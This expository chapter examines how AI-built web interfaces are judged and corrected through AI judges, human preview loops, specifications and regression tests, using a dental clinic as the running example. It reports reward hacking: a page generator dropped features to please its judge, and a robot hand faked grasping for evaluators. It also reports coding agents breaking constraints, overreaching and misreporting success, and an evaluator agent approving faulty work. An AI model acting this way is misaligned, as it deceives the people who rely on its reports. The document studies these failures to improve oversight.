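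The objection has more force when the requirement depends on one person's reaction. If the page has to feel calm to the owner, only she can say whether it does, and a judge that predicts her verdict can only add mistakes. It can save her time by discarding versions she would almost certainly reject, but its approval can't count as hers. If the standard is the share of fifty patients who call the page calm, a prediction is more likely to be right, because mistakes about individuals may partly cancel out. Bougie and colleagues likewise think their system is more useful for estimating how a population will respond than for making claims about any single user. Simulating twenty people who each answered five questions cost between 7 and 25 cents per interface, after a one-time training cost of a few hundred dollars.

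Standards also change, because people revise their criteria as they look at outputs and because fashions shift. A purple gradient counts against a page in Anthropic's rubric because so many AI-generated pages have one. If generators learn to avoid it, they will presumably overuse something else, which a judge using the old rubric won't penalize.

The obvious reply is to update the judge. *CARE* (2026), which deals with training language models on rubrics, proposes rewriting a criterion when a model finds a loophole in it, and adding a new one when the rubric misses a new kind of bad answer. Choubey and colleagues repeat their entrance test whenever the experts' reference judgements or the judges change. An owner whose taste has shifted could make eight new choices. This answers the objection as long as somebody keeps supplying new human judgements. That person no longer has to look at every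 page, but still has to look at enough of them to notice when the judge is out of date.

Optimisation is the hardest of these problems, because training a generator to satisfy a judge can make the judge less reliable. A judge that predicts people's preferences well on ordinary pages may fail on pages a generator has produced to score highly. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a model that learned to build interactive pages from an AI judge's scores. The model could raise its score by simplifying the visual design or leaving out features, even though this made the pages look worse, because the judge was insensitive to those losses.

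A similar problem arises when the reward covers only part of what people want. *WebUIProof* (2026) found that training on interaction tests alone produced bare but working interfaces, while training on visual scores alone improved the looks without ensuring that the page worked. Training on both gave the most balanced results. In text tasks, models in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) learned to satisfy the judge used in training, but their answers showed no matching improvement when graded by a stronger judge.

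Researchers have several remedies, most of which make it harder for the model to learn what the judge rewards. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, which raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. For the interactive pages, the researchers had a capable model make reference versions before training, and took points off any new page that looked clearly worse than its reference. Choubey and colleagues hid the grading from the model and kept some judgements, by experts or a separate AI judge, out of training. If the training judge's scores rise for one type of task while the held-out scores stay flat, the system suspends that type of task until a person has reviewed it.

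These precautions can work. In blind comparisons, experts preferred the pages of Choubey and colleagues' trained model to those of the original model 60% of the time. However, the trained model's pages for different briefs were slightly more alike than the original's. Variety was the only goal the researchers missed, and the resemblance recalls the pages that drifted towards "museum quality".

The clinic can run into a mild form of the same problem without training a model, by choosing among many versions. Suppose the agent makes fifteen booking pages and keeps the one with the highest score. That page may be good, or the judge may have overrated it, and the more versions there are, the more likely it is that the judge has greatly overrated one of them. The owner can guard against this by looking at the top three or four pages herself, in random order and without their scores.

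## The preview loop as a form of oversight

When the clinic's owner opens the best-scoring pages herself, she can choose between them and ask for changes. This preview loop is the main safeguard for many people who build software with AI, and sometimes the only one. How much it protects them depends on what they do at each step and how much of the software a preview can show.

### The steps of the loop

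Sarkar and Drosos worked out the steps from five videos, about eight and a half hours in total, of programmers talking aloud while vibe coding. The programmers were making an animated diagram, new features for a gaming site, a tool for chatting about code, and a site that helps international students apply for jobs. The table applies the cycle to the clinic.

| Step | What the person contributes | The receptionist's version |
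|---|---|---|
| Set a goal | A choice of what matters next | Patients should be able to move an appointment |
| Prompt the model | Words for the goal and limits on it | "Add a way to change the time and leave the rest alone" |
| Review the code | Knowledge of what the code should look like | She skips this because she can't read code |
| Accept or reject the edits | Permission | She accepts everything |
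| Test the application | Actions to try | She moves a made-up appointment from Monday to Tuesday |
| Identify faults or improvements | A judgement about what is wrong | Monday's slot still looks taken |
| Refine the prompt or edit by hand | A diagnosis, or at least a description | She describes what she saw |
| Repeat | A decision about when to stop | She stops when the move works |

Since the receptionist can't review the code, her test is her only check on it. The programmers in the videos read code quickly, looking at how much of the screen was green for added lines or red for deleted ones and checking a few familiar names. One of them accepted a large batch of edits within two seconds. Reading this quickly seems to have worked mainly because they already knew what such code should look like.

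Testing also changed what the programmers wanted. The one who built the chat tool discovered that it needed a stop button only by running it. Another removed a box that the model had added without being asked and noticed that there was no login button.

But early choices can be hard to undo. In another video, a programmer building an exchange-rate app asked for historical rates, and the model supplied a date picker for a single day. He had wanted a range of dates but accepted the result as good enough. When he later asked explicitly for a range in another part of the app, the new code still fetched a single day. Sarkar and Drosos use the term "context momentum" for the way earlier prompts and outputs push later ones in the same direction.

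The loop doesn't always end with a satisfied user. Of the 96 sources Siddeeq and colleagues found that discuss how vibe coding sessions develop, 49 describe people prompting and patching repeatedly without getting closer to a solution, and 46 describe the model losing earlier context. These are counts of sources, not sessions, so we can't infer from them how often a session goes wrong.

All the programmers in the videos were performing for an audience, and one skipped a test with the words "let's just wing it", perhaps to keep the video moving. None of them was a beginner, so the study doesn't show how well the receptionist would do.

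### A screenshot, a click-through and a real task

People say they have "tried" a page whether they glanced at a picture of it or worked with it all morning. What they can find depends heavily on which they did.

A screenshot of the booking page shows the layout, colours and wording. The owner can see in a few seconds that the heading is too large or that the page calls a cleaning a "hygiene visit", but can't tell from the screenshot whether a button works.

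In a few minutes, the receptionist picks a slot, enters a made-up name, presses "Book" and sees a confirmation. She now knows that the page responds and that one path through it can be completed. But she knew exactly what to do, and nothing depended on the result, so she had no reason to go back, hesitate or change her mind.

To test the preview on a real task, she could enter every phone booking into it for a morning while keeping the clinic's usual diary as the official record. The first caller needs a crown, which takes two slots in a row, but the page can book only one. The second caller puts her on hold to find a calendar, and the form has gone blank by the time he returns. She probably would not have tried either case on purpose, and neither she nor the agent had thought about the parts of the page involved.

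The stop button in the chat tool was a discovery of this kind. People don't notice that a stop button is missing from a picture of a chat window, but they want one when a long, useless answer is filling the screen.

Using the preview for real work takes preparation as well as time. A preview is often less secure than the finished product, so the receptionist should change the callers' names and numbers. She also needs a realistically full diary, because a page with only six appointments never runs out of free slots.

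### What form the reaction takes

When the owner sees something she dislikes, she has to tell the agent. She could choose between two versions, write a comment, mark the spot, or change the page herself. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) compared these four forms of feedback at Apple in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*.

The researchers asked 21 professional designers to react to screenshots of pages generated by Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available coding model. Each designer spent ten and a half minutes on each form of feedback. The researchers turned every reaction into a pair of pages, one of which the designer supposedly preferred. For rankings, the preferred page was the one the designer had picked. For comments and marks, a language model revised the page as the designer had asked, and the researchers assumed that the revision was better. For direct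 revisions, they counted the designer's edited page as better.

Six human–computer interaction experts then chose the better page in each pair without knowing which one the designer was supposed to prefer. The experts were independent of the designers but belonged to the research team. The table shows how often they agreed with the designer and how a model did after training on each kind of feedback.

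| Form of feedback | Pages or pairs | Time for each | Experts agreed | Model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two pages | 1,063 | 12.5 seconds | 49.2% | Worst of all |
| Written comments | 152 | About 1.5 minutes | 57.3% | No gain |
| Comments attached to marks on the page | 181 | About 1.2 minutes | 63.6% | Best |
| Direct revision | 64 | 3.45 minutes | 76.1% | Better than the original |

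Designers ranked 4.8 pairs a minute, so they could make more than 16 rankings in the time one revision took. But the experts agreed with the rankings only about as often as expected by chance, and a model trained on them got worse. The best model was trained on designers' marks on the page, even though the experts agreed more often with revisions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to quantity, since the designers had marked nearly three times as many pages as they had revised.

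The better page is easier to recognise in a revised pair than in a ranked one, so the results don't show that designers judge badly when they rank and well when they revise. An automatic score had already removed the weaker pages before the ranking, so designers often had to choose between two pages of similar quality, whereas a revised pair contains the same page with and without a repair. The 6.3-point gap between comments and marks could also be due to chance. If the 695 expert ratings were spread evenly over the four forms, the standard error of that gap would be about 5 percentage points.

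The training result is based on 405 comparisons between the outputs of six models, about 27 for each pair, with the same six experts as judges. That is enough evidence to take the advantage of marks over rankings seriously, but not enough to settle whether marks are better than revisions.

When an owner's own taste is the standard, low agreement with outsiders isn't a reason to avoid ranking. But the agent learns very little from her choice between two versions, because it can't tell what she liked about the one she chose or whether she disliked both.

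The figure for written comments is less reassuring, because that condition closely resembles one turn of the preview loop, in which a person says what is wrong and a model revises the page. In 42.7% of cases, the experts preferred the page before the revision. Some of this will be due to differences in taste, and some to the model's failure to carry out vague requests such as improving the "information hierarchy". Newer models probably follow comments better, as Wu and colleagues expected, but the owner should still compare each new version with the previous one rather than assume it is better.

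Marking the spot seems to be the best habit for the clinic, but a receptionist who only marks spots may refine the details of a page and miss that its structure is wrong. Designers who could draw on the page wrote shorter comments, averaging 42 characters instead of 87, and made more of them per page. However, their marks tended to concern details such as text size, while free comments more often dealt with the page as a whole.

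### A backflip and a hand that seemed to grasp

People were teaching AI systems by reacting to their behaviour long before coding agents existed. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people trained simulated robots by comparing short video clips.

The procedure was a loop. The robot moved more or less at random, and a person saw two clips of a second or two and picked the one that looked closer to the goal. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that would predict such choices. If the scores of two clips are A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

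> e^A / (e^A + e^B)

Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The robot then practised movements that earned high scores, and the person compared clips of the new movements.

In this way, a one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define with a rule, because the rule has to set how much turning, height and balance count at each moment. If the rule is bad, a robot can satisfy it by falling over backwards. The researchers spent two hours writing such a rule themselves, and they reported that it produced a less elegant flip.

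Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it looked as if it was holding the object. The evaluators approved what they saw, and the training rewarded whatever they approved. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

Both robots learned from the same kind of feedback. A video shows nearly everything that makes a backflip good, but a video from one angle doesn't show whether a hand has closed around an object.

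### Whether trying and correcting amounts to control

Someone who relies on the preview loop might argue that whoever tries every version and has the last word on changes controls the product. The argument needs four premises:

1. What matters about the product shows in the preview.
2. The person visits the places where the product fails.
3. The person reacts to substance and not to polish.
4. A correction changes what the person asked for and nothing else.

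If any of these is false, a product can go through many rounds of correction and still not do what its owner wants. The evidence on them varies in strength.

### What a preview leaves out

Suppose a patient opens her appointment and the page requests "appointment 118" from the back end. The back end should check that the appointment belongs to her before sending it. The page looks identical without that check, but a stranger who changes 118 to 119 can then read the next patient's name, phone number and reason for coming.

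In 2025 the programmer Matt Palmer documented a fault of this general kind in Linkable, a site built with the AI app builder Lovable to turn LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. The site worked as a visitor would expect, but a small change to one of its requests returned the whole table of users. A scan of 1,645 Lovable apps then found exposed data in 170. The missing access rules were real, though Palmer had an interest in finding faults because he worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable.

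Other evidence suggests that Linkable was not an isolated case. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) reviewed 101 blogs, articles and similar sources and found reports of vibe-coded applications without any authentication, the step that establishes who a user is.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) measured security more systematically. They collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects, and used an automatic scanner to compare the code before and after each change. When agents had written at least 99% of the code, it introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people had written themselves. The rate for code that people and agents had written together was much closer to the rate for human code.

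The scanner looks for suspicious patterns, so some of these weaknesses may be harmless. People may also leave different kinds of work entirely to agents, such as web applications, which can be attacked in more ways. The 99% threshold measures who wrote the code, not whether anyone read it. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about what causes the weaknesses, but it suggests that they are more common in the code that people are most likely to judge by its behaviour.

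People can make previews show more, as the researchers in 2017 did by adding white lines, but somebody has to know which hidden thing to reveal. The agent could display the database next to the page, so that the receptionist sees a record disappear when she cancels. It could also collect outgoing e-mails in a test mailbox and let her log in as a second patient who tries to open the first one's appointment. These additions would make several of the clinic's requirements visible. The receptionist will think of the e-mail, because she has seen patients miss one, but she is much less likely to think of appointment 119.

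### Running it once to see

Even a fault that would show in the preview stays hidden if nobody tries the case that triggers it. The clinic has two dentists and, say, four kinds of appointment. Patients are new or returning, use a phone or a computer, and want to book, move or cancel. That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 96 combinations. If one is broken and the receptionist tries ten different ones at random, she has about a 10% chance of finding it.

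For *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among professional developers, novices and people with no programming background. In all three groups, the typical answer to "I usually run the code once to see if it works" was 4 out of 5 (agree), with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers call this practice run-and-see validation.

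The same respondents typically also agreed that they tested or reviewed the code carefully before using it. They may do both, or they may regard one successful run as a careful test. A survey can't distinguish these two cases, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

Experience made more difference once something had gone wrong. People without a programming background were more likely than professionals to prompt again instead of looking for the cause, and more likely to give up because they could not understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always checked code before using it, and the only people who never did were non-developers. A further analysis found that the hours people spent coding without AI predicted checking better than their group did.

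In the earlier review by Fawzy and colleagues, 36% of 132 passages about checking described people who skipped it and relied on whether the code ran, while 29% described manual tests or edits. But the review left out accounts by experienced developers who checked their code critically, because it didn't count these as vibe coding. We therefore can't use the 36% to estimate how many users of AI coding tools skip their checks.

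People don't try things at random. The receptionist will begin with what patients do every day, so the faults she misses will tend to be rare ones, especially if she tests the interface with a morning of actual phone bookings. This helps less with faults that are rare and serious, such as a cancellation that deletes the wrong patient's record.

The agent could also visit all 96 combinations itself and show her only the odd results. It would then reach the broken ones, but it would still have to recognise the faults. It can detect a crash without help, but it needs a criterion or someone who knows the clinic to recognise that a confirmation offers a nervous child the wrong dentist.

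### Polish and substance

An interface that looks finished can make people less critical, and a language model can produce one in its first draft. With older prototypes, users could tell from the grey boxes and missing pictures that the underlying work was incomplete.

There is less direct evidence for this worry than its popularity suggests. Vibe coders surveyed by Fawzy and colleagues generally agreed that AI-generated code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly, so they know about the problem. The earlier review argues that quick success creates an illusion of correctness, and 64% of its passages about people's experiences describe fast, easy progress, but it does not measure whether those people overlooked more faults. Researchers could test this by giving one group a polished booking page and another group a plain one, each with the same five faults, and counting how many each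 group reports.

People who work with agents often push back. In *SWE-chat*, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Baumann and colleagues also sorted the sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type, even in sessions where the agent wrote practically everything, was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and objects to details.

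Users objected in half of all turns, which is often enough to count against the idea that they approve whatever looks good. But these users were open-source developers who had chosen to have their sessions recorded, so they are poor stand-ins for a receptionist. An objection also shows only that the user noticed something. The categories do not separate complaints about a colour from complaints about lost data, so a user could object in half of all turns and still not notice a serious fault.

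The share of agent-written code that users kept is equally hard to interpret. Overall, 59.4% ended up in the project. The share was 65.0% when the agent wrote almost everything and 55.9% when people and agents shared the work. The agents may have done better work in the first case, or the users may have looked less closely. Baumann and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

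Appearance can also be a requirement in itself. If a page is supposed to feel calm, the clinic needs the owner's reaction to how it looks. The risk is that she lets this reaction replace a different judgement, for example by assuming that the records behind an orderly-looking page are in order too. She can reduce this risk by testing the functions on a plain version before she looks at the design.

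### What else a correction changes

The receptionist asks for larger time slots, and the agent enlarges them. It also rewrites the calendar and drops the rule that hides lunch breaks. She checks the slots, finds them larger and moves on. Every correction can break something that she has already tested and has no reason to check again.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions to see how agents depart from what developers want. A model extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In a sample that experts checked, 93% of the episodes were genuine. Each could belong to more than one type:

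- In 38% of episodes, the agent broke a constraint that the developer had stated.
- In 27%, it misread what the developer meant.
- In 23%, it misreported its own work, for instance by declaring it a success too early.
- In 10%, it did something beyond the request.

In one case, a developer wanted a minimal change to let one database column stay empty, and the agent expanded it into a full procedure for converting the database.

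These percentages are shares of episodes, not of requests, so they don't mean that agents break 38% of the constraints people give them. They also include only departures that the developer noticed. Extra changes are easy to miss, so the 10% probably understates how common they are compared with more obvious faults. The study isn't independent of *SWE-chat*, because more than a quarter of its sessions came from an earlier release of that dataset.

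Misreporting is particularly awkward for someone who judges by preview. The receptionist may use the agent's own summary to decide where to look. If it lists only the slots as changed, she will look only at the slots.

The same data also offer some support for the loop. In most episodes the log doesn't show the outcome, but where it does, the developer had to ask explicitly for the repair 91% of the time, so human correction prompted repairs that the agents rarely made on their own. About nine in ten episodes led to lost time and trust rather than irreversible damage. Tang and colleagues also found that the overall rate of episodes fell over time, although broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them. The sessions end in April 2026, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

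Ordinary precautions can contain much of the problem. One programmer in the videos told the model to "just do phase one", which left less room for unrequested work. The agent can save each version so the receptionist can compare the old and new pages. It can also rerun tests for everything she has already approved, so she has less to recheck herself.

The four premises therefore support a weaker claim than the original one. Someone who tries and corrects each version can reject what she sees and, over many rounds, bring the visible product much closer to what she wants. But she can't vouch for what the preview hides or for paths through the interface that she never tried. A clinic can still rely on the loop for the page's look and feel, as long as something else checks the database.

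### The same loop run by strangers

Companies and researchers have also turned the preview loop into a public contest. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* introduces Code Arena, a website where anyone can ask for an application, such as a text editor with a dark mode. Two models each plan and build a version, and the visitor can watch them do it, then open and use the results. The visitor then votes for the better version, considering whether it works, how easy it is to use, how closely it matches the request, and how it looks.

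The votes feed a leaderboard. According to Arena (2026), the web development ranking had collected 391,241 votes on 90 models by 19 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 then had a score of 1654 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had 1593. If the scores follow the Elo scale that such contests normally use, a lead of 61 points corresponds to an expected share of votes of

> 1 / (1 + 10^(−61/400)) ≈ 0.59

The higher-ranked model would therefore win about 59% of direct comparisons and lose 41%, so a model with a clear lead on the leaderboard can still often make the worse page.

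Code Arena improves on the Apple study by letting visitors use a running page instead of looking at a screenshot. In other respects it is a weak version of the preview loop. A vote is a ranking, the least informative of the four forms of feedback. Most visitors presumably don't need the application they asked for, so they have little reason to use it for a real task. They will notice a broken button or an ugly colour, but hardly anyone will check whether the editor keeps private notes private.

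Having many voters helps with some of these weaknesses. Careless votes partly cancel out, and hundreds of thousands of visitors will try more parts of an interface than one receptionist. But more votes can't correct a mistake that most voters share. If a page only appears to save a document, as the robot hand only appeared to grasp, a thousand people who never reopen the document will all vote for it.

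These votes can shape later models. LMArena describes them as a way of measuring models and doesn't say that anyone trains on them. But a high rank is good publicity, which gives developers a reason to build models that voters like. Wu and colleagues show how preferences between pages can become training data. A model tuned this way would apply the voters' tastes whenever a request leaves something open. The first page the receptionist sees may therefore already reflect thousands of choices by people with no experience of running a dental clinic.

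## Criteria first, preview first, or both

Long before AI agents existed, programmers had to choose between writing criteria first and reacting to a working version. In 1982, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the two approaches in an experiment.

### Seven teams, one product

Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, had seven student teams build the same small program to estimate the cost of a software project from a description of its parts. The formulas came from a book, so most of the work was on the interface, which made up about 70% of the code.

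Four teams specified first, handing in a requirements document in week three and a design in week six. The other three wrote neither, but had to demonstrate a prototype, a rough working version, in week five. All seven delivered a finished product after ten weeks. The researchers then used each product and scored it from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, list the averages:

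| | Specifying teams | Prototyping teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Functionality | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Robustness (few crashes, no lost data) | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Ease of use | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Ease of learning | 3.7 | 4.9 |

The prototyping teams needed about 45% less effort and 40% less code than the specifying teams. Their products were easier to use and learn, while the specifying teams' products did more and failed less. The scores for these four qualities add up to about 18 for both groups. The specifying teams also produced more coherent designs and parts that were easier to fit together.

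Both groups wrote about six lines an hour, so the prototyping teams saved time by writing fewer lines. Kwan and Berry describe a likely reason in *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey of such experiments. A specifying team would welcome a new feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would add it only if there was time. Having fewer features may also have made the prototyped products easier to learn.

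Seven teams are too few to settle much. Even if all three prototyping teams had beaten all four others on ease of use, chance alone would produce that result once in 35 tries, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven. The prototyping teams also had more programming experience, an average of 53 months against 36, which may explain some of the hours they saved. Experience doesn't easily explain why their products were less robust. Teams may have done better at whatever their method made them think about early.

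### Two teams that mixed the methods

In 1990, Mathiassen and Stage had five students at Aalborg University build the same product in two teams. The students followed Boehm's spiral model, in which a project proceeds in cycles. In each cycle, the team sets goals, identifies the uncertainty that most threatens the project, and writes a specification or builds a prototype to resolve it.

The two products averaged 7.2 for functionality, 7.8 for robustness, 7.0 for ease of use and 6.0 for ease of learning, higher than both earlier groups on all four measures. But the Aalborg students had better computers and fewer other courses, and they worked longer, averaging 743 hours. Two of the three people who scored the products had also supervised the students. Mathiassen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the absolute scores.

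It is fairer to compare how each group's total divides among the four qualities. Robustness made up 28% of the total for both the mixed and the specifying teams, but 21% for the prototyping teams. Ease of use made up 25% for the mixed teams and 26% for the prototyping teams, but 18% for the specifying teams. The mixed teams seem to have kept a main strength of each method. They did not keep the prototyping teams' advantage in ease of learning, which made up 27% of the prototyping teams' total but 21% of the mixed teams' total.

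Mathiassen and colleagues explain the benefit of combining the two approaches with what they call the principle of limited reduction. Writing a specification simplifies the world, and someone has to try the result to find out whether the simplification was harmless. The clinic's rule of one patient per slot, for example, doesn't work for crowns, which take two slots. Trying things out also produces new information that someone has to organize. After a week with the preview, the receptionist might have forty remarks, some of them contradictory, and would need a written list to make sense of them.

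Kwan and Berry wrote that nobody had studied a mixture of the two methods, apparently unaware of the Aalborg teams, but some of the cases in their survey are relevant. Among 29 products from 17 internet companies, quality tended to be higher when customers gave feedback early, and also when teams put more effort into designing the software's structure. In another case, a programmer spent nearly five months instead of two on the specification for a drawing program, which she wrote as a user's manual and revised through eleven versions. She still finished within the planned ten months because programming and testing went much faster than expected. However, her customer had already used prototypes by earlier students and so knew unusually well what he wanted, which weakens the case as evidence for specifying first.

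### What agents change

The 259 hours that separated the two groups matter much less now because an agent can write a product of this size in minutes or hours. The scarce resource is the time of people who can say what they want and check whether they got it.

The prototyping teams left out features because they had no time to build them. Agents write code quickly enough to remove that limit too, so a preview can fill up with features as easily as a specification can.

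On the other hand, people can now easily try many versions. In *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer (2009) found that even under tight deadlines, people who could iterate on a design task outperformed those who couldn't. Newcomers who iterated did as well as experienced people who didn't.

The clinic would also lose little by throwing its first page away. It could use that page to learn what it wants, write down those criteria, and have the agent start again without its earlier guesses. The danger is that the new page will lack details the owner liked but never mentioned.

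Few studies directly compare specification-first and prompt-first work with AI. In the best controlled one, *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people write a small Python function with ChatGPT. Half worked on a function that suggests free meeting times in a calendar, which is close to the clinic's problem. The researchers ran 33 hidden tests on each function and asked participants to predict their results.

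| What people wrote before prompting | Tests failed, out of 33 | Predicted score compared with actual |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.5 | 23 points too high |
| A short template, including Given/When/Then criteria | 19.7 | 6 points too high |
| A full list of rules, including what must always hold, what must never happen and how to treat unusual cases | 11.4 | 22 points too low |

The short template barely helped, but the full list nearly halved the failures, mostly by preventing violations of rules that must always hold. People who wrote nothing failed 93% of the tests of such rules, compared with 31% for those who wrote the full list. For the clinic, this suggests that a general rule, such as "at most one active appointment for each dentist and slot", helps an agent more than a single example of two patients pressing "Book".

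Specifications with acceptance criteria did worse than those without them. Onagh and Nayebi suspect that people wrote acceptance criteria for harder specifications. The short template had a field for acceptance criteria and the full one, as printed, did not, so the result may only reflect which template people used, which is a simpler explanation. The rules in the full list are also acceptance criteria, though they were not labeled that way in the template.

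The experiment used GPT-4o, an old model, and the difference between no specification and a full one was no longer statistically significant in an adjusted statistical model that corrected for multiple comparisons. The functions also had no screen, so there was nothing to preview. For visual output, the pattern resembles the one from 1984. In *Towards Effective Generation of Interactive Visualizations with Vibe Coding* (2026), participants generally thought that prompting got them to a first prototype sooner, but the code, although mostly functional, was weak in the details.

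It is also unclear whether the agent or the person needs the specification. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from having to think through one's goals before handing over the work. One team they quote used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) with specifications as with direct prompting and took about twice as long, but could not prove that the code was better.

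Researchers could test this by comparing three groups of people. The first would write a specification and give it to the agent, the second would write one but withhold it from the agent, and the third would write none. In Onagh and Nayebi's study, participants who reused more of their specification in their prompts failed 14.1 tests on average, against 19.5 for those who reused less, but this difference was not significant after adjustment.

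### Anthropic's game maker

The Anthropic author who automated the judging of page designs also tried combining criteria and previews on whole applications. The one-sentence request was for a program for making simple, old-fashioned video games, with a level editor, an editor for the characters' pictures, rules for how characters behave, and a mode for playing the finished game. Claude Opus 4.5 built the program once as a single agent and once as a team of three.

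In the team, a planner first expanded the sentence into a specification with 16 features over ten stages. The author had told the planner to leave out technical details, because a mistake in them would spread to everything built on them. Before each stage, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. They settled on 27 criteria for the level editor stage. The generator then wrote the code, and the evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and checked the database. A stage failed if any of its scores fell below a fixed threshold.

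So the agents wrote criteria before the code, but only for one stage at a time, and judged the work by using it. This avoids having to foresee every detail at the start, which long specifications try to do and tend to get wrong.

The single agent's program looked about right when the author opened it. Then the author noticed that the panels wasted most of the window and that nothing explained what order to do things in. The game itself didn't work. Characters appeared but did not respond to any input. The code that defined the characters had no working connection to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed this.

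A criterion such as "when the player presses the right arrow, the character moves right" would have caught this fault, but trying the game also caught it. The failure supports having someone or something use the program before delivery, but it doesn't favor criteria over previews.

In the team's version, the author could move a character and play. But playing still revealed three problems:

- Nothing told the user to create pictures and characters before filling a level.
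- A character that jumped onto a platform ended up overlapping it.
- One level contained a wall too high to jump over, so the author got stuck.

Now that someone has found the overlap and the wall, criteria ruling them out would be useful. An automated test can check that a character and a platform never occupy the same space, and probably also that a player can finish every level. The missing guidance is harder to test for, because someone would have to watch newcomers use the program.

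The evaluator also needed a lot of human help. In early runs, it described real faults, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The author read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. The author's judgement therefore shaped the result even though nobody tried the program until the end.

Anthropic reports that the team cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. With one run of each, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the criteria, the separate evaluator or simply more work. A useful comparison would be a single agent on the same budget, with a person who tries each version and asks for corrections. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) gives some reason for caution. In repeated runs from one detailed specification, more reasoning effort made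 first attempts more reliable, but a tool for testing the page in a browser did not.

With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the author dropped the stages and had the evaluator test only at the end. The task was to build a program for composing and recording music. The evaluator found that users could not drag pieces of music along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. But Claude can't hear, so it was little help in judging how the music sounded. The author concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably on its own.

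### From a complaint to a test

The agent may fix a problem that someone complained about after trying a preview, then reintroduce it in a later change. To prevent this, the clinic can turn people's reactions to the preview into checks that the agent repeats after every change.

Suppose the receptionist moves an appointment from Monday to Tuesday and Monday's slot still looks taken. The agent should first write a test that repeats her steps and confirm that it fails on the current page, since a test that passes while the fault is still there is useless. The agent then repairs the page, confirms that the test passes, and keeps the test.

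Such a test may be too narrow. If it covers only Monday's slot with one dentist, it can miss the same fault elsewhere. The receptionist and the agent need to work out the general rule behind her complaint, which is that moving any appointment frees the old slot and fills the new one. The agent also shouldn't derive the expected result from the existing code, because the test would then confirm whatever the code does, including its mistakes.

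Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, describe a tool that helps people who can't read code to state such rules. The user clicks on a button in the running app and then on the things that should change when someone presses it. The tool turns this into a statement of the form

> P(event | action) = 1

which means that the event must follow the action every time. A 0 in place of the 1 means that it must never follow. The tool then searches the code for any path that breaks the rule, without running the app.

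The researchers' preliminary study shows why the clinic should keep a lasting record of its rules. Three AI systems each built a scheduler for workshop speakers, with the rule that each speaker could have only one slot. When a later prompt allowed several speakers to share a slot, all three systems dropped the original rule. The clinic's page could similarly lose its double-booking rule if the owner asked for group appointments.

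Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults in four apps to break rules they had already written. FlowCheck found all 30 without false alarms, while the best AI model they tried found 26. This shows that the tool checks rules accurately, but it doesn't show that a receptionist would think of the right rules.

The tool could fully express and check only 11 of the 23 failures in the preliminary study. It can trace where a displayed total comes from, but it can't check whether the sum is correct. It also can't detect faults that depend on timing, such as one that occurs when two patients press "Book" at the same moment.

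### From an approved screen to a reference image

If the owner likes a page but can't say why, the clinic can save a screenshot of it as a reference. A visual regression test compares this reference with a new screenshot after every change and marks the differences. *Visual comparisons*, a page in the manual for the widely used browser-testing tool Playwright, explains that the first run creates the reference and later runs compare against it. When someone has changed the page on purpose, one command replaces the reference. The clinic would have to run the test with a fixed date and made-up appointments, because otherwise the calendar would look different every day.

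Visual regression tests can catch damage that nobody thought to write a criterion for. Watanabe, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?*, examined 189 issues that these tests had flagged in open-source projects. About 40% concerned layout, 28% other aspects of appearance and 15% colour. But 35 were not primarily about style, including vanished text and components that displayed the wrong state. In one project, a panel disappeared from a separate component after developers reorganised the basic layers of the interface.

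A reference image can show that a page is different, but not that it is worse. If the page was cold when the clinic stored the image, the test passes as long as the page stays cold and fails if the agent makes it calm. Watanabe and colleagues describe a case in which the stored image showed a column that had become too wide, and a developer argued that the new version, which the test had flagged, was correct.

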